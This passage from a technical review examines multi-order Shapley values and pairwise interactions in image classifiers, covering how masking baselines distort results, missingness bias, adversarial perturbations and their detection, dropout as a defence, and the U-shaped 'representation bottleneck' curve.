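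Deng and colleagues tested the stability of their interaction strengths by repeating the sampling. In the conference version, repeated estimates differed by less than 5% on average with more than 100 contexts, and by less than 10% with more than 200 pairs. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but an upward bias would recur each time. This bias affects the middle orders but not the two extremes, where the interaction is computed exactly. One remedy is to split a pair's contexts into two independent halves and multiply the two average interactions. The expected product is the square of the true interaction, with no bias from sampling noise.

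#### Averages over all pairs

Ren and colleagues mostly report signed averages over pairs. As shown earlier, three neighbouring points on the random-masking curve V(s) give this average for each order, without the error from using only 200 pairs.

On a fine grid, however, neighbouring points of the curve are so close together that sampling noise can hide the bend between them. Points that are h regions apart give a clearer result:

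V(s+2h) − 2·V(s+h) + V(s)

This equals h² times a weighted average of the interactions from order s to order s+2h−2, with the most weight on the middle orders. If the three averages come from independent samples and the outputs vary about equally at the three levels, the noise is about the same as for neighbouring points. With h = 10, the weighted average is multiplied by 100, but it combines 19 orders into one number.

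## How does the way a region is hidden change the result?

More samples reduce the random error in an order's value, but not any error caused by the pixels that replace the hidden regions. These pixels cover far more of the image at low orders than at high ones. On a 16 × 16 grid, they fill at least 255 of the 256 cells at order 0, but at most one cell at the highest order.

The filling also determines what it means for a region to be absent. If a bird has a black wing and the baseline value is black, hiding the wing changes no pixels, so the wing's value is 0 at every order, however much the network relies on it.

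### What each filling leaves in or adds

The simplest filling is a constant colour. A baseline of zero paints hidden cells black, or the average colour if it is applied after the network subtracts that colour from every image. A mean baseline uses the average colour of the dataset, which is often a dull grey. Both remove the content of a region but add squares with sharp edges. A 14 × 14 grid has 364 borders between neighbouring cells. If half the cells are visible at random, about 183 borders separate a visible cell from a hidden one, compared with about 4 when only one cell is visible. Artificial edges are therefore most common at middle orders, even though the filled area is largest at low orders.

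Blurring avoids most of the sharp edges but keeps coarse shapes and colours. When every region is hidden, the image is still a blurred photograph, so order 0 measures what one sharp patch adds to that photograph rather than what the patch does on its own.

Other methods fill the hidden regions with many different contents and average the outputs. Some take the contents from randomly chosen images, which ignores any relation between the hidden and visible regions. *Conditional* filling instead draws contents that are plausible given the visible regions. This produces more natural images, but Ren, Zhou and colleagues point out that it requires a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation.

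Conditional filling can also reverse the order profile. Take the bird network, v = E + 3·E·B + 6·E·B·W, and let each letter now equal 1 if that part appears in the image, whether it is original or filled in. Suppose that half of all images contain a bird with all three parts, the other half contain none of them, and the grass is equally common in both. With everything hidden, the average output is 5. As soon as one part of the bird is visible, the filling supplies the other two and the output is 10. The eye's values become:

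| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Conditional filling | 5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

The interaction between eye and beak at order 0 changes from 3 to 10 − 10 − 10 + 5 = −5, even though the network is the same in both rows. The first row reflects only how the network's formula combines the parts, while the second also reflects how well each part predicts the others in the dataset.

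### One product and two baselines

Ren, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect of a constant baseline with a function of two inputs:

f = w·(x_p − 2)·(x_q − 3), with x_p = 3 and x_q = 4

The output for the complete input is w. If the baseline values are 2 for x_p and 3 for x_q, hiding either input makes one factor zero, so the output is zero unless both inputs are visible. If both baseline values are 1, the output is 2w with both inputs hidden, −2w with only x_p visible and −w with only x_q visible. The scores are then:

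| | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x_p at order 0 | 0 | −4w |
| x_p at order 1 | w | 2w |
| Shapley value of x_p | 0.5w | −w |
| Shapley value of x_q | 0.5w | 0 |
| Interaction | w | 6w |

With the second choice, x_p appears to have a strong effect of its own, and its Shapley value changes sign. The inputs x_p and x_q play similar roles in the function, but x_q now scores zero.

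This is an instance of a theorem in the same paper. The theorem concerns a function that is a product of factors (x_j − δ_j), where a baseline value is correct if it equals δ_j, which makes the product zero. If every baseline value is correct, the function has a single Harsanyi dividend, the joint effect of all its inputs. If k values are wrong, this effect splits into up to 2^k effects, and all the new ones involve fewer inputs. For example, a product of five inputs with two wrong baselines has one effect of three inputs, two of four and one of five.

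One of the test functions in the paper, the product of five inputs that all equal 1, shows what this does to the orders. Each input has these values:

| Order m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All baselines 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| All baselines 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The ordinary Shapley value hardly changes, but an effect that appeared only at the highest order now appears at every order. A baseline that barely affects Shapley values can therefore still distort the order profile. The largest numerical change here is at order 4, even though more regions are filled in at low orders. The changes at low orders are smaller, but they make values nonzero that were exactly zero before.

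Whether a baseline is "correct" also depends on how the function is written. Expanded, the first example is w·x_p·x_q − 3w·x_p − 2w·x_q + 6w, which appears to include a separate effect of each input. Ren, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity for a similar function and use Occam's razor to choose the baseline that gives the fewest effects. This convention is reasonable, but a network may not have, for every region, a single value that removes all of that region's effects. In another of their examples, one input appears as (a − 0.5) in one product and as (a + 0.5) in another, so no single baseline value removes both.

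### Measuring what remains after masking

Ren, Zhou and colleagues also tried to measure how well each filling works on real images. They took 20 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 20 from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, divided each into an 8 × 8 grid, and filled a random set of cells. To calculate a ratio R, they added up the absolute dividends in the masked image, subtracted the same sum for an image of white noise, and divided the result by the sum for the original image. The noise term represents weak effects they consider unavoidable. They take a low R as a sign that the filling removed most of the original effects and created few new ones.

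| Filling | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |
| Mean | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blur | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
| Conditional | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Learned baseline | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |

The mean colour was the best of the existing fillings on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, so the results don't support a general preference for one constant colour. Baselines learned by training had the lowest ratio on both datasets.

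A lower ratio isn't always better, though, because good masking should leave the effects of the visible regions unchanged. If we hide the bird's wing perfectly, the effect of the eye and the effect of the eye and beak together remain, which gives a ratio of 4/10 before the noise correction. A filling that also suppressed these effects would give a lower ratio.

The value of 1.17 for zero filling on MNIST is also hard to interpret, because the ratio can't exceed 1 if masking and the dividend calculation use the same baseline. In that case, any set with a hidden region has a dividend of exactly zero, and all other sets keep theirs. Either the calculation used a different baseline for the masked images, or the value contains estimation error, which is plausible because an 8 × 8 grid has 2^64 dividends. The table is therefore better for rough comparison than for measuring how much of a region's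 information remains.

### Learning the baseline from low orders

Ren, Zhou and colleagues learned the baselines by keeping the network fixed and adjusting the filling with gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, each of the 64 cells had its own colour, so there were 192 numbers to learn. They wanted as few large dividends as possible, but counting them all would take too long. Since wrong baselines break large joint effects into smaller ones, they penalised low orders instead.

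The baseline values were learned with two losses. One adds up the absolute values of the low-order Shapley values. The other adds up the absolute marginal contributions in individual small contexts, so that positive and negative contributions from different contexts can't cancel. For images, both losses cover orders up to a fifth of the number of regions. Learning the CIFAR-10 baselines took 3 hours and 44 minutes on one graphics card. Starting from zero or from the mean led to similar baselines, except for a few values with more than one local optimum.

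If a researcher chooses the baseline to make low-order values small, finding small low-order values is no longer evidence about the network. Suppose the output is 5·x, where x is the brightness of one patch. The patch contributes 5·(x − b) at every order, where b is the baseline. For a single image, both losses are smallest at b = x, which makes the patch look irrelevant. For a shared baseline across many images, they are smallest when b is the median brightness. In both cases, the network still responds directly to the patch, but training has picked the baseline that makes this response look smallest.

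The same solution exists for any network, because if the baseline is the image itself, hiding a region changes nothing and the values at every order are zero. Sharing one baseline across many images prevents this extreme case, but the preference for small low-order values remains. By the efficiency property of Shapley values, any reduction in the sums over regions at low orders has to reappear at higher orders, unless the new baseline changes the output for the fully hidden image.

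An appendix to the paper reports that low-order values and effects did fall compared with those for zero baselines. This confirms that the optimisation worked. The tests against known answers have a similar limit:

- On 100 artificial functions, the method recovered between 98% and 99% of the correct baseline values. The researchers had defined the correct values as those that switch off the joint effects in each function, so the test shows that the losses find the baselines their rule prefers.
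- On functions from an earlier study by Tsang and colleagues, accuracy was between 87% and 92%. This test covered 61 of the 92 inputs. It left out inputs that don't interact with any others, which are the ones for which the preference for small effects is most misleading.
- For Shapley values on simple sums and products, the optimal baselines gave 100% correct answers, compared with 83% for zero and 73% for the mean. The correct answers again came from the description with the fewest effects.
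- On a decision tree for MNIST digits, learned baselines reached 96.84%, against at most 93.37% for the alternatives. In the version of this test in the appendix, all four methods scored between 90.82% and 90.87%.

Learned baselines may still be useful for giving a short description of a network's output. But a claim about the relative strength of different orders requires a baseline chosen by a criterion that doesn't involve the orders.

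### When the network reacts to the mask

A network can also respond to the filling as if it were part of the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting error *missingness bias*. They studied it mainly in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. Such a network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so an experimenter can't leave the hidden region empty.

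The researchers took 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. With half the patches blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least salient patches first, so the loss of important content can't be the whole explanation.

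They also measured how closely each new prediction was related to the original one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. With a quarter of the image masked, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. If each image is divided into a 14 × 14 grid, a quarter is 49 patches, and all orders from 0 to 146 use images with at least that many hidden. Three quarters of the orders would therefore be measured on images where the network's errors often have little to do with the visible content.

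Hiding regions with black patches could make high-order interactions appear strong. If the patches keep the output for the correct class low until most of the image is visible, the random-masking curve is nearly flat at first and steep at the end. Low-order values are then small on average and high-order values are large, even if the network could have recognised the object from a few patches without the black squares around them.

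Other constant colours and random noise gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias, but completely blurred images were still roughly recognisable. Very large patches also reduced the bias, which is another reason not to compare order profiles from different grids.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the colour used to mask an image changes the explanation. They used LIME, which masks random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the outputs to score each part. They ran it with eight baseline colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little more than random ones. Multi-order Shapley values also rely on masked images, so researchers can run the same check at each order. If the values at an order change with the colour, they are not a reliable property of the network alone.

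Training on masked images can reduce the problem. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under masking, and LIME's scores were clearly better than random ones at identifying patches whose removal changed the prediction. But the retrained network has different parameters, so its multi-order Shapley values describe how it uses partial images and may not apply to the network the researcher originally wanted to explain.

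### Dropping patches instead of filling them

An experimenter can hide a region from a *vision transformer* without filling it in. The model cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its attention layers then combine information across the tokens and can take any number of them. The experimenter can therefore remove the region's token before the attention layers and leave the positions of the others unchanged.

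Jain and colleagues found that a vision transformer of similar size to the ResNet kept most of its original predictions even when they dropped large parts of the image. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining with missing patches made little difference, so the original network can be used as it is. Part of the advantage comes from the network itself, because the transformer was also much more stable than the ResNet when both received black patches. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

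Dropping hidden patches also affects the values at each order. Suppose a simplified network averages the evidence from all the tokens it receives and outputs 0 when it has none. One of four patches provides evidence of 8 and the other three provide none. If we replace hidden patches with neutral tokens that carry no evidence, the first patch adds 8/4 = 2 at every order. If we drop them, the network averages over only the remaining patches, so the first patch's values at orders 0 to 3 are 8, 4, 2.7 and 2. The output for the complete image is 2 in both cases, but replacing patches shows no interactions, while dropping them shows strong redundancy. Real attention is more complicated than a plain average, but its weights also add up to one over the available tokens, so removing some tokens gives more weight to the rest.

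Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, used patch dropping to calculate Shapley values and interactions of order 0, then used these to select groups of important patches. They argue that a fixed filling can remove information from an image and introduce new features. To their knowledge, most earlier studies of Shapley values and interactions used convolutional networks with such a filling.

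Results from Sumiyasu and colleagues also suggest that nearly blank images remain difficult for a transformer. When they added patches to an empty image, the correct class sometimes ranked first very early, while its probability was still very low. Adding more patches could then make the prediction switch between several classes. A large change in log-probability at order 0 may therefore occur while the network's predicted class is still unstable.

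The layer at which patches are removed also affects the result. Sumiyasu and colleagues compared removing patches before the first attention layer with blocking attention to them only from a later layer onward, and found that early removal identified the important patches better. When blocking starts late, the earlier layers have already passed information from the hidden patches to the visible ones, so the hidden patches can still affect the output.

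## Do adversarial perturbations act mainly on high-order interactions?

Ren and colleagues concluded in 2021 that adversarial perturbations act mainly on high-order interactions. They measured interactions between pairs of regions before and after an attack and found the largest changes when nearly all of the image was visible. The pattern is clear in their data, but part of it may arise because an attack is designed for the complete image, and small contexts hide most of that image.

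### The experiment

The researchers tested six convolutional networks for ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They used a standard version of each and an adversarially trained version, which had learned from attacked images. They also tested PointNet++, a network that classifies three-dimensional objects.

They attacked the images with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). PGD calculates how each pixel affects the network's error, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. It keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit, ε. They set ε to 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range, and each step to 2/255.

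Attacks with the same pixel limit would affect a standard network far more than an adversarially trained one, so the researchers matched the attacks by their effect on the networks' raw class scores. Attacks that aimed for any wrong answer lowered the correct class's score by about 8. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class changed the gap between its score and the correct class's score by about 8.

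They then measured the interactions on the clean and attacked images. The output v(S) was the log-probability of the correct class, and hidden regions were set to their average value over the input images. In the standard ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while orders below 0.5n changed little. On the 16 × 16 grid, order 0.95n means about 243 other regions are visible. If the sampled pairs are typical, a region's average contribution at this order rises by 0.01 with each additional visible region in the clean image and falls by 0.059 in the attacked one.

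High orders were also the most affected when Ren and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 measurement with a baseline of zero, and when they tested a ResNet-50 trained with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to images. When they measured the log-probability of the wrong class the attack targeted, high-order interactions rose instead of falling.

Stronger attacks produced larger changes. Between 4 and 32 PGD steps, the change at order 0.95n grew from 0.23 to 0.61, and the change at order 0.7n grew from 0.05 to 0.15. The ratio between the two stayed close to 4, so extra steps enlarged the changes across orders without concentrating them further at high orders. The researchers report correlations above 0.96 between the number of steps and the change at each order, but each correlation uses only four attack strengths.

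In one older description, adversarial perturbations consist of high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Interactions distinguished clean from attacked images better than frequencies did, by a standard measure of how well two groups separate. Another older description uses the rank of an image, the number of simple patterns needed to build it. Reducing the rank to a quarter raised high-order interactions much more in attacked images than in clean ones. This would be expected if the reduction simply discards much of the perturbation, so it isn't separate evidence about how the attack works.

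### How much do the high orders contribute to the attack?

A large change in an interaction doesn't necessarily change the output much, because in the decomposition that Ren and colleagues use, order m has a weight proportional to n − 1 − m. That factor is about 127 at order 0.5n and 12 at order 0.95n.

They report each order's share of the total absolute change in average interactions, summed over the 11 orders they measured. Multiplying these shares by the weights shows how much each order contributes to the change in output, here scaled so that the largest contribution in each network is 1:

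| Order | Share of change, standard ResNet-18 | Share, adversarially trained | Contribution to output, standard | Contribution, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 5.5% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.4n | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 9.5% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.8n | 10.3% | 10.8% | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 14.4% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
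| 0.95n | 38.3% | 16.0% | 0.84 | 0.15 |

In the standard network, the interaction at order 0.95n changes 18 times as much as the interaction at order 0.5n, but contributes only 1.7 times as much to the change in output. The contributions are almost equal from order 0.7n upward. In the adversarially trained network, they peak at order 0.4n. It is therefore fair to say that perturbations act mainly on high-order interactions in the standard network if "high-order" means everything above about 0.6n, but not if it means only the orders at which nearly the whole image is present.

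The weights are also partly a convention, since the formula that starts from the leave-one-out values gives more weight to high orders instead. Ren and colleagues also leave out the change in the effects of regions shown alone, arguing that a single pixel matters little. But their grid has 256 regions, each a patch of 14 × 14 pixels, so the sum of these effects may not be negligible.

#### A problem with the size of the numbers

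The reported interactions look too large to be averages over all pairs. Order m contributes (n − 1 − m) times its average interaction to the output. If the reported values were such averages, the changes between orders 0.7n and 0.95n under the attack with four PGD steps would together lower the log-probability of the correct class by about 290, and the reported changes at low orders are too small to cancel this. The probability of the correct class would be divided by about 10^126, far more than four steps could plausibly achieve.

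This rough calculation interpolates the unmeasured orders, but interpolation can't explain a gap that large. Either the 200 pairs sampled per image were not typical of all 32,640, or the calculation used a different scale from the one described. The relative pattern across orders may still be informative, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

### Small contexts hide the attack

PGD searches for a perturbation that works on the complete image. At order 0.1n, the masked images show only about a tenth of the regions, and so about a tenth of the perturbation, while at order 0.95n they show nearly all of it. Low-order interactions would therefore change less even if the network were equally sensitive at every order.

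The experiment exposes interactions of different orders to very different amounts of the attack, so an attack designed for masked images would be a fairer test. If PGD lowered the output on random sets of, say, 77 visible regions and low-order interactions still barely changed, the case for their robustness would be much stronger.

*Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) tries to separate sensitivity from exposure in a related setting. It adds small random noise and finds that joint effects of few variables are more stable than those of many. Effects that involve more variables are exposed to more noise, but their signal also grows with the number of variables, and the median ratio of noise to signal was about the same for all sizes. The stability finding supports the idea that large joint effects are less stable, but it concerns the number of variables that act together,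 not the number of visible regions. Random noise is also a much weaker test than an attack that searches for the network's weaknesses.

#### The bend in the masking curve

If the sampled pairs were typical, the average interaction at order 0.95n would equal the second difference V(245) − 2·V(244) + V(243) on the random-masking curve. The finding would then mean that, in attacked images, the average log-probability of the correct class bends sharply downward as the last hidden regions are revealed.

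Such a bend can arise without any interaction between parts of the perturbation. Suppose the raw score of "bird" is 8 above that of the only other class, however much of the clean image is visible. The perturbation in each of 256 regions reduces this lead by 8/256, whatever else is visible, so no two regions interact on the scale of raw scores. The two classes tie when the whole attacked image is visible.

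On the log-probability scale, they do. With half the perturbation visible, the lead is still 4 and the log-probability of "bird" is −0.018. With all of it visible, the log-probability is −0.69. Most of the fall comes at the end, because the network is so confident at first that losing part of its lead hardly matters. The resulting change in interactions resembles the measured one:

| Order | Measured share of change, standard ResNet-18 | Share in the example |
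|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.8n | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 26.2% |

A steep rise towards high orders therefore does not show on its own that an attack relies on collaboration across the image. Measuring the same interactions on raw scores would show how much of the rise comes from the logarithm of the probability.

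The interactions in the example are about 300 times smaller than the measured ones, although the problem with the size of the reported numbers makes this comparison uncertain. The example predicts that high-order interactions fall for the wrong class too, whereas Ren and colleagues found that they rise. That rise suggests the perturbation's effect on the raw scores also accelerates as the image becomes complete.

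The network might produce this acceleration by combining parts of the perturbation over large areas, as Ren and colleagues believe. Alternatively, the uniform patches covering the hidden regions might disrupt the perturbation nearby, so that it reaches full strength only when few regions are hidden. Using the zero baseline doesn't rule this out, because it is also a constant colour. Repeating the experiment on a vision transformer, with hidden patches dropped instead of filled, would help distinguish the two explanations.

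### Does the mutual-information proof settle the question?

Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that high-order interactions are more sensitive. It replaces the log-probability with *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. In this version, v(S) is H(S), the average uncertainty about the network's answer when only the regions in S are visible. We can then write the interaction between regions i and j in context S as

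[H(S) − H(S∪{i})] − [H(S∪{j}) − H(S∪{i,j})]

The first bracket is the information region i gives about the answer, measured by how much it reduces uncertainty. The second is the information region i still gives once region j is visible. The difference is the information the two regions share, a form of *mutual information*. It can be negative if the regions are more informative together than separately.

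The second line of the proof in the supplement by Ren and colleagues reverses the signs of all four entropies. The proof ends with the second bracket minus the first, labelled as the shared information. The next proof defines shared information with the opposite sign, as in the formula above. The proposition is correct under that definition, so the error affects only the proof.

The result doesn't show that high-order interactions are more sensitive to perturbations, though, because it only rewrites an interaction in terms of information. Ren and colleagues argue informally that perturbations affect high-order interactions more because these interactions depend on larger contexts, which contain more perturbed pixels.

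Perturbing more pixels doesn't necessarily change an interaction more. Suppose an image contains many redundant signs of a bird, any one of which is enough to identify it. Once the context is large enough to include one, the remaining uncertainty is zero and so is the interaction. A small perturbation that leaves most of the signs intact won't change this, but it could have a much larger effect in contexts of one or two regions. Whether large contexts amplify or dilute a perturbation depends on the network, so it has to be measured.

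The experiment also differs in two ways. First, the entropy is an average over many images, whereas PGD computes a perturbation for one image. Second, uncertainty can be low when the network is confidently wrong, and then the log-probability of the correct class is low too. According to the supplement, uncertainty and this log-probability move in opposite directions when the prediction is correct, but a successful attack makes the prediction wrong.

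### Why are adversarially trained networks different?

Attacks had a larger share of their effect at low and middle orders in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones. To explain this, Ren and colleagues compared the networks on the ratio D^(m), which measures how consistently a pair's interaction keeps the same sign across contexts. The ratio was higher in adversarially trained networks, especially at low orders.

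The researchers take this to mean that adversarial training teaches a network small image features that are specific to one class. In their example, a network that has learned distinctive small features of a peacock is hard to fool into classifying a peacock as a bicycle, because an attacker would have to build a bicycle out of peacock features. The attack therefore has to change the small features.

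The comparison between networks is more reliable than the shape of a single D^(m) curve, because both kinds of network had the same number of sampled contexts. But a consistent sign doesn't prove that a feature belongs to one class, as explained earlier. The experiment also doesn't test whether a higher ratio makes these networks difficult to attack. Adversarial training changes many properties of a network, and any of them could be responsible.

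Matching attacks by their effect also makes the perturbations differ in size, because lowering the correct class's raw score by 8 takes a larger perturbation in a network that resists attacks. A larger perturbation is more likely to affect the output even when only a small part of it is visible, so low-order interactions could change more in that network without any difference in what the two networks learned. Also comparing the networks under perturbations of equal size would test this.

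A separate experiment on recovery shows how different the perturbations can be. Ren and colleagues attacked images with a limit of 16/255 and ten steps, then ran a second PGD attack that pushed them back towards the correct class. They measured the distance from the original image, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, before and after the second attack:

| Network | Before second attack | After second attack | Change |
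|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 9.72 | 13.57 | +3.85 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 9.56 | 13.40 | +3.84 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 9.67 | 13.51 | +3.84 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 18.69 | 11.45 | −7.24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 18.34 | 12.68 | −5.66 |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 18.55 | 13.26 | −5.29 |

The second attack brought the images closer to the originals in adversarially trained networks but moved them further away in standard networks. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to low-order interactions, which they consider easier to reverse.

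A simpler reason may be that most pixels kept moving in the same direction at each step when adversarially trained networks were attacked, so an attack in the opposite direction would retrace much of the path. The perturbations for these networks came close to a distance of 24, which is roughly the distance if every colour value in a 224 × 224 image moves by the full 16/255. The shorter distances in standard networks suggest that successive steps often cancelled, which would make reversing the attack less direct.

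Later work is consistent with the original claim. Deng and colleagues trained networks to favour certain orders and report that those biased towards low orders are more robust, although they tested this on tabular data.

### Leave-one-out scores as an attack detector

Ren and colleagues also used multi-order Shapley values to explain an existing method for detecting adversarial images, *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). *ML-LOO* calculated leave-one-out scores for the probability of the predicted class. These scores are the Shapley values of order n − 1.

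Leave-one-out scores are the only multi-order Shapley values that include interactions of the highest order, n − 2. Ren and colleagues argue that these interactions are the most sensitive to attacks, and that leave-one-out scores should therefore be the most sensitive of these values.

However, including one more order of interactions gives leave-one-out only a slight advantage over Shapley values of neighbouring orders. On a 16 × 16 grid, leave-one-out accumulates average interactions from 255 orders, and the Shapley value one order below accumulates 254 of them. Interactions at order 0.95n, where the measured change was largest, enter the 12 highest-order Shapley values. The argument would be stronger if it favoured leave-one-out because it takes little compute rather than because it is unique.

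The detector also uses the spread of the scores rather than their size. Yang and colleagues found that scores are more widely spread in adversarial images, as measured by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. An attack that lowered every region's score by the same amount would change the average without changing the spread. A change in the average interaction therefore doesn't explain the detector's success unless it also makes the regions' scores differ more. Yang and colleagues suggest that attacks move images into an unstable area near the boundary between classes, where some features suddenly matter a great deal.

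They report that the spread works near that boundary but fails when the network is highly confident in the wrong class. The choice of scale probably explains why this seems to conflict with the finding that stronger attacks change high-order interactions more. Suppose hiding a region lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by 1. A probability of 0.6 would fall to about 0.36, while a probability of 0.9999 would fall by less than 0.0002. In a very confident network, all the scores are therefore close to zero, and so is their spread.

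To detect confident mistakes as well, Yang and colleagues calculated leave-one-out scores for neurons in the middle layers, where signs of uncertainty remained. They used logistic regression, a simple method for separating two groups, to combine the spreads of the scores for different neurons. They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 2,000 adversarial images per attack, half for training and half for testing. It outperformed the earlier detectors they compared it with. Its success depends on middle-layer scores, which are not included in the Shapley values of the network's final output, so the highest order explains only part of the method.

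### Can dropout remove the attack?

If attacks depend on large joint effects, removing those effects should restore the correct answer. *Dropout*, which switches off random inputs or units and is usually used to prevent overfitting during training, removes large joint effects more often than small ones. Suppose each region of an image stays visible with probability 0.7, independently of the others. An effect that needs one region then survives with probability 0.7, one that needs two regions with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and one that needs ten with probability 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028.

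Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) analyzed how dropout affects pairwise interactions in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*. If r of the s units in a context remain, the fraction of patterns involving q context units that survives is C(r,q)/C(s,q), which falls as q grows. They conclude that dropout weakens interactions overall, provided that most of the patterns have effects with the same sign. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, interactions between hidden units were weaker with dropout. That experiment concerns what a network learns, whereas removing an attack means changing an image for a network that has already been trained.

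Ren and colleagues tested the second use on adversarial images from ImageNet. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, dropped random pixels from the result, and filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels. For comparison, they used *cutout*, which covers one square of the image. The square was 112 pixels wide, or a quarter of the image. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images that the networks then classified correctly:

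| Network | Cutout | Dropout 0.1 | Dropout 0.2 | Dropout 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 7.12 | 19.62 | 35.55 | 44.14 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 10.63 | 28.53 | 45.53 | 52.33 |
| DenseNet-161, standard | 11.32 | 27.16 | 46.15 | 56.35 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.92 | 22.46 | 33.78 | 39.18 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 24.27 | 23.23 | 35.23 | 41.54 |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 35.65 | 24.65 | 39.25 | 45.74 |

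In standard networks, even a dropout rate of 0.1 corrected more than twice as many images as cutout. In adversarially trained networks, the same rate corrected no more images than cutout, and clearly fewer for DenseNet-161. Higher dropout rates corrected more images than cutout in every network. Ren and colleagues conclude that removing high-order interactions is a more fundamental defence than cutout.

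The test doesn't remove interactions between regions in the sense used for the earlier measurements. Each cell of the 16 × 16 grid contains 196 pixels, and a dropout rate of 0.3 replaces about 59 of them, so every region remains visible with some of its pixels changed. The probabilities of 0.49 and 0.028 therefore apply to sets of pixels rather than sets of grid cells.

The filling alone may also explain the result. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so averaging them restores most of the original content. A perturbation can change sign from one pixel to the next, and averaging then cancels much of it. Dropout with this filling would therefore preserve most of the photograph while erasing part of the attack.

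This could favour dropout even in a network without any interactions. Suppose the network favours the correct class by 5 on the clean image and the perturbation subtracts 5.5, so the attack barely succeeds. Dropout at 0.3 removes 30% of the perturbation, and the filling restores the photograph, so the correct class leads by 5 − 3.85 = 1.15. Cutout removes a quarter of both the photograph and the perturbation, which leaves 3.75 − 4.125 = −0.375, so the answer is still wrong. The researchers stopped each attack at its first success, so many of their images may have been similarly close to being classified correctly.

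Testing other fillings would help to show which explanation is right. Restoration of the photograph would be a less likely cause if constant-coloured pixels worked as well as local averages, and a more likely one if a light blur corrected just as many images. Dropping whole grid cells would test the effect of large joint interactions more directly, although the mask itself might affect the network's output. None of these tests would establish how cutout works as a defence, because it was designed for use during training and here it was applied only afterwards.

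## Do networks learn low and high orders more strongly than middle ones?

Deng and colleagues found that the interaction between two regions is usually strong when very few or nearly all of the other regions are visible, and weak when about half of them are. They call this a "representation bottleneck" and attribute it to the way networks learn. The pattern also appears in networks for photographs, text and tabular data. But averaging over different sets of visible regions could produce the pattern even if interactions were just as strong in half-covered images.

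### The U-shaped curve

The *relative interaction strength* at order m is the absolute value of I^(m)(i,j), averaged over pairs and images, divided by the mean of these averages over all orders. In the bird network, where v = E + 3·E·B + 6·E·B·W, the average absolute interactions of the six pairs are 0.5, 2 and 3.5 at orders 0, 1 and 2. Their mean is 2, so the relative strengths are 0.25, 1 and 1.75. Relative strengths always average 1, so if interactions grow at one order, the relative strengths at the other orders fall even if the interactions there haven't changed.

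The conference version covered AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of smaller photographs. It also covered multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks of fully connected layers, trained on two tables, one with 12 variables from census records and one with 10 variables for recognising commercials in television news. The relative strength was usually high below order 0.1n and above order 0.9n, and low near 0.5n. The curve was similar when each image was normalised separately so that images with large interactions didn't dominate.

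Deng and colleagues (2025) report the same U shape for five vision transformers, five networks that classify 3D shapes from sets of points, and four language models, including BERT. The curve took this shape by the tenth epoch (pass through the training data) and kept it until training ended.

ICLR 2022, a machine learning conference, chose the original paper as one of 55 oral presentations from 3,391 submissions. However, all of the evidence above comes from the same research group, and most later work adopts its method of measuring interactions.

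### An explanation from training

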